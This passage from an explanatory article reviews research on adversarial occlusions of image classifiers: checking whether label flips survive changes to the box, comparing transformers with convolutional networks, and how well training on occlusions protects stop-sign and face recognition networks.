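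If the original box was black and only the eight black boxes among the 53 versions flip the label, the colour of the box is the likely cause. If only the five versions at the original position flip it, the flip depends on exact placement, and the box may be hiding one very small feature or cutting an edge at a point that affects the label. If nearly all 53 flip the label and the boxes on the background don't, the classifier probably relies on something that the box hides. A new label such as "crossword puzzle" suggests that the classifier is responding to the box itself.

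The box's sharp corners can also affect the label. Shitole and colleagues slightly rounded the edges of their visible patches so that the network wouldn't mistake corners for features, and testing a soft-edged box as well would be useful. On a transformer, one can also delete the tokens under the box, which hides a little more of the image because it removes every patch the box touches.

There is no natural cut-off for how many versions a flip must survive, so it is better to report the whole distribution, for example that 60 of 200 flips survived at least 90% of the versions and 50 survived fewer than 10%. A low survival rate is partly to be expected, because the search selected the occlusion for working with one fill at one position, and many such flips only just cross the boundary between two labels.

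Even if the label flips under every version of the occlusion, the test with people is still needed to tell whether the classifier is at fault. A box over the first digit of the 45 sign will change the label with almost any fill, because that digit is necessary to identify the sign.

### How do different kinds of classifier compare?

In recent tests, transformers usually classify images with unoptimised occlusions more accurately than older convolutional networks do. King and colleagues tested architectures from 2022 or earlier on 80 ImageNet photographs with stripes in three colours. ViT-B/16 gave the right label in every colour condition for 71 of the photographs, and ResNet-101 for only 18. The networks also differ in how they were trained, so architecture may not explain the whole gap.

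The direction of the stripes also mattered. Most transformers did best with horizontal stripes, while newer convolutional networks that borrow ideas from transformers did best with vertical ones. Both did worst with diagonal stripes. A test with only one direction could therefore favour one kind of network.

Much of the transformers' advantage may simply be higher accuracy. Kassaw and colleagues found that Swin-B and ResNet-50 both lost about 17 percentage points of accuracy between fully visible and mostly hidden objects. Swin-B stayed ahead because it started 18 points higher. ViT-B lost only 6 points but had the lowest accuracy on fully visible objects. CompositionalNet, which has a mechanism for handling occlusion, lost 24 points. Earlier work had found it better than ordinary networks, but tested it on a much narrower set of vehicle images.

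A classifier that does well on average has little protection against a search for occlusions that change its label. *STROKE* flipped almost as many labels on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50, and Gu and colleagues' optimised squares fooled a small transformer more often than ResNet-50.

For vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, the evidence is less direct. *Beyond the Visible* (2025) tested 22 of them against people on questions such as whether a bottle is partly hidden or how much of an object is hidden. Using a larger model or having it reason before answering was not enough to master the task, though models released since August 2025 may do better. These questions test whether a model understands that one thing is in front of another. A model could fail them and still correctly name a bottle partly covered by a small black box.

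### Does training on occlusions prevent new flips?

At each training step, Wu and colleagues slid a grey rectangle over the image to find the position where the network did worst. They then optimised a texture inside the rectangle and trained the network to give the right label despite the occlusion. To save time, they also tried using the network's gradient to shortlist positions.

On 40 stop signs with a set of small optimised stickers, an ordinary network was right 25% of the time and the best of the new networks was right 90.5% of the time. A network trained against slight changes to every pixel was right only 42.5% of the time. The new networks were trained against rectangles, so their protection carried over to a related attack with stickers of a different shape. The protection also lowered accuracy on ordinary road signs from 98.7% to 92.5%.

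The face recognition results show how far the protection extends. The networks had to tell ten people apart and were trained on rectangles covering about 10% of the image. The test used square patches of several sizes at random positions, with textures optimised to make the network name one particular person.

| Occluded area | Ordinary network | Trained on 100 × 50 rectangles | Trained on 70 × 70 squares |
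|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 41.2% | 97.8% | 97.3% |
| 15% | 19.4% | 97.2% | 96.5% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 81.2% | 63.2% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 24.2% | 44.1% |

Accuracy stayed high for patches up to 1.5 times as large as those in training but fell sharply for larger ones. Some of the mistakes at a patch size of 25% may be reasonable, since a patch that large can hide most of the features that distinguish a face.

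Training with one fill may help very little with another. King and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on small images with a random square covered, then tested it on images with squares in colours taken from the image. Accuracy was 61.6% without covered squares in training, 62.3% after training with black squares and 65.7% after training with coloured ones. The small gain from black squares could be due to chance. A small transformer gained 2.3 points from coloured squares and nothing from black ones.

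The amount hidden also affects accuracy. Gijzen and colleagues trained several copies of a network, each with grey masks of a different maximum size, and each copy did best on images with about that much hidden. They therefore built a system that detects whatever is in front of the car, paints it grey, estimates how much is hidden and picks the copy trained for that amount. The system did considerably better across all levels of occlusion than a network trained directly on cars behind vegetation.

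Training therefore reduces flips caused by the kinds of occlusion used in training and by fairly similar kinds. To find out how far this reduction extends for a particular classifier, one has to search again on new images with a different fill, shape and area. Repeating the old search could be misleading, as it was for the network that Bastani and colleagues retrained.

Removing the reasonable flips before training also makes sense. A network that learns to output "45" when the first digit is hidden has to base that label on something other than the digit, perhaps the background or how common each sign is in the training set. It may then output "45" with the same confidence when the hidden digit is a 3.
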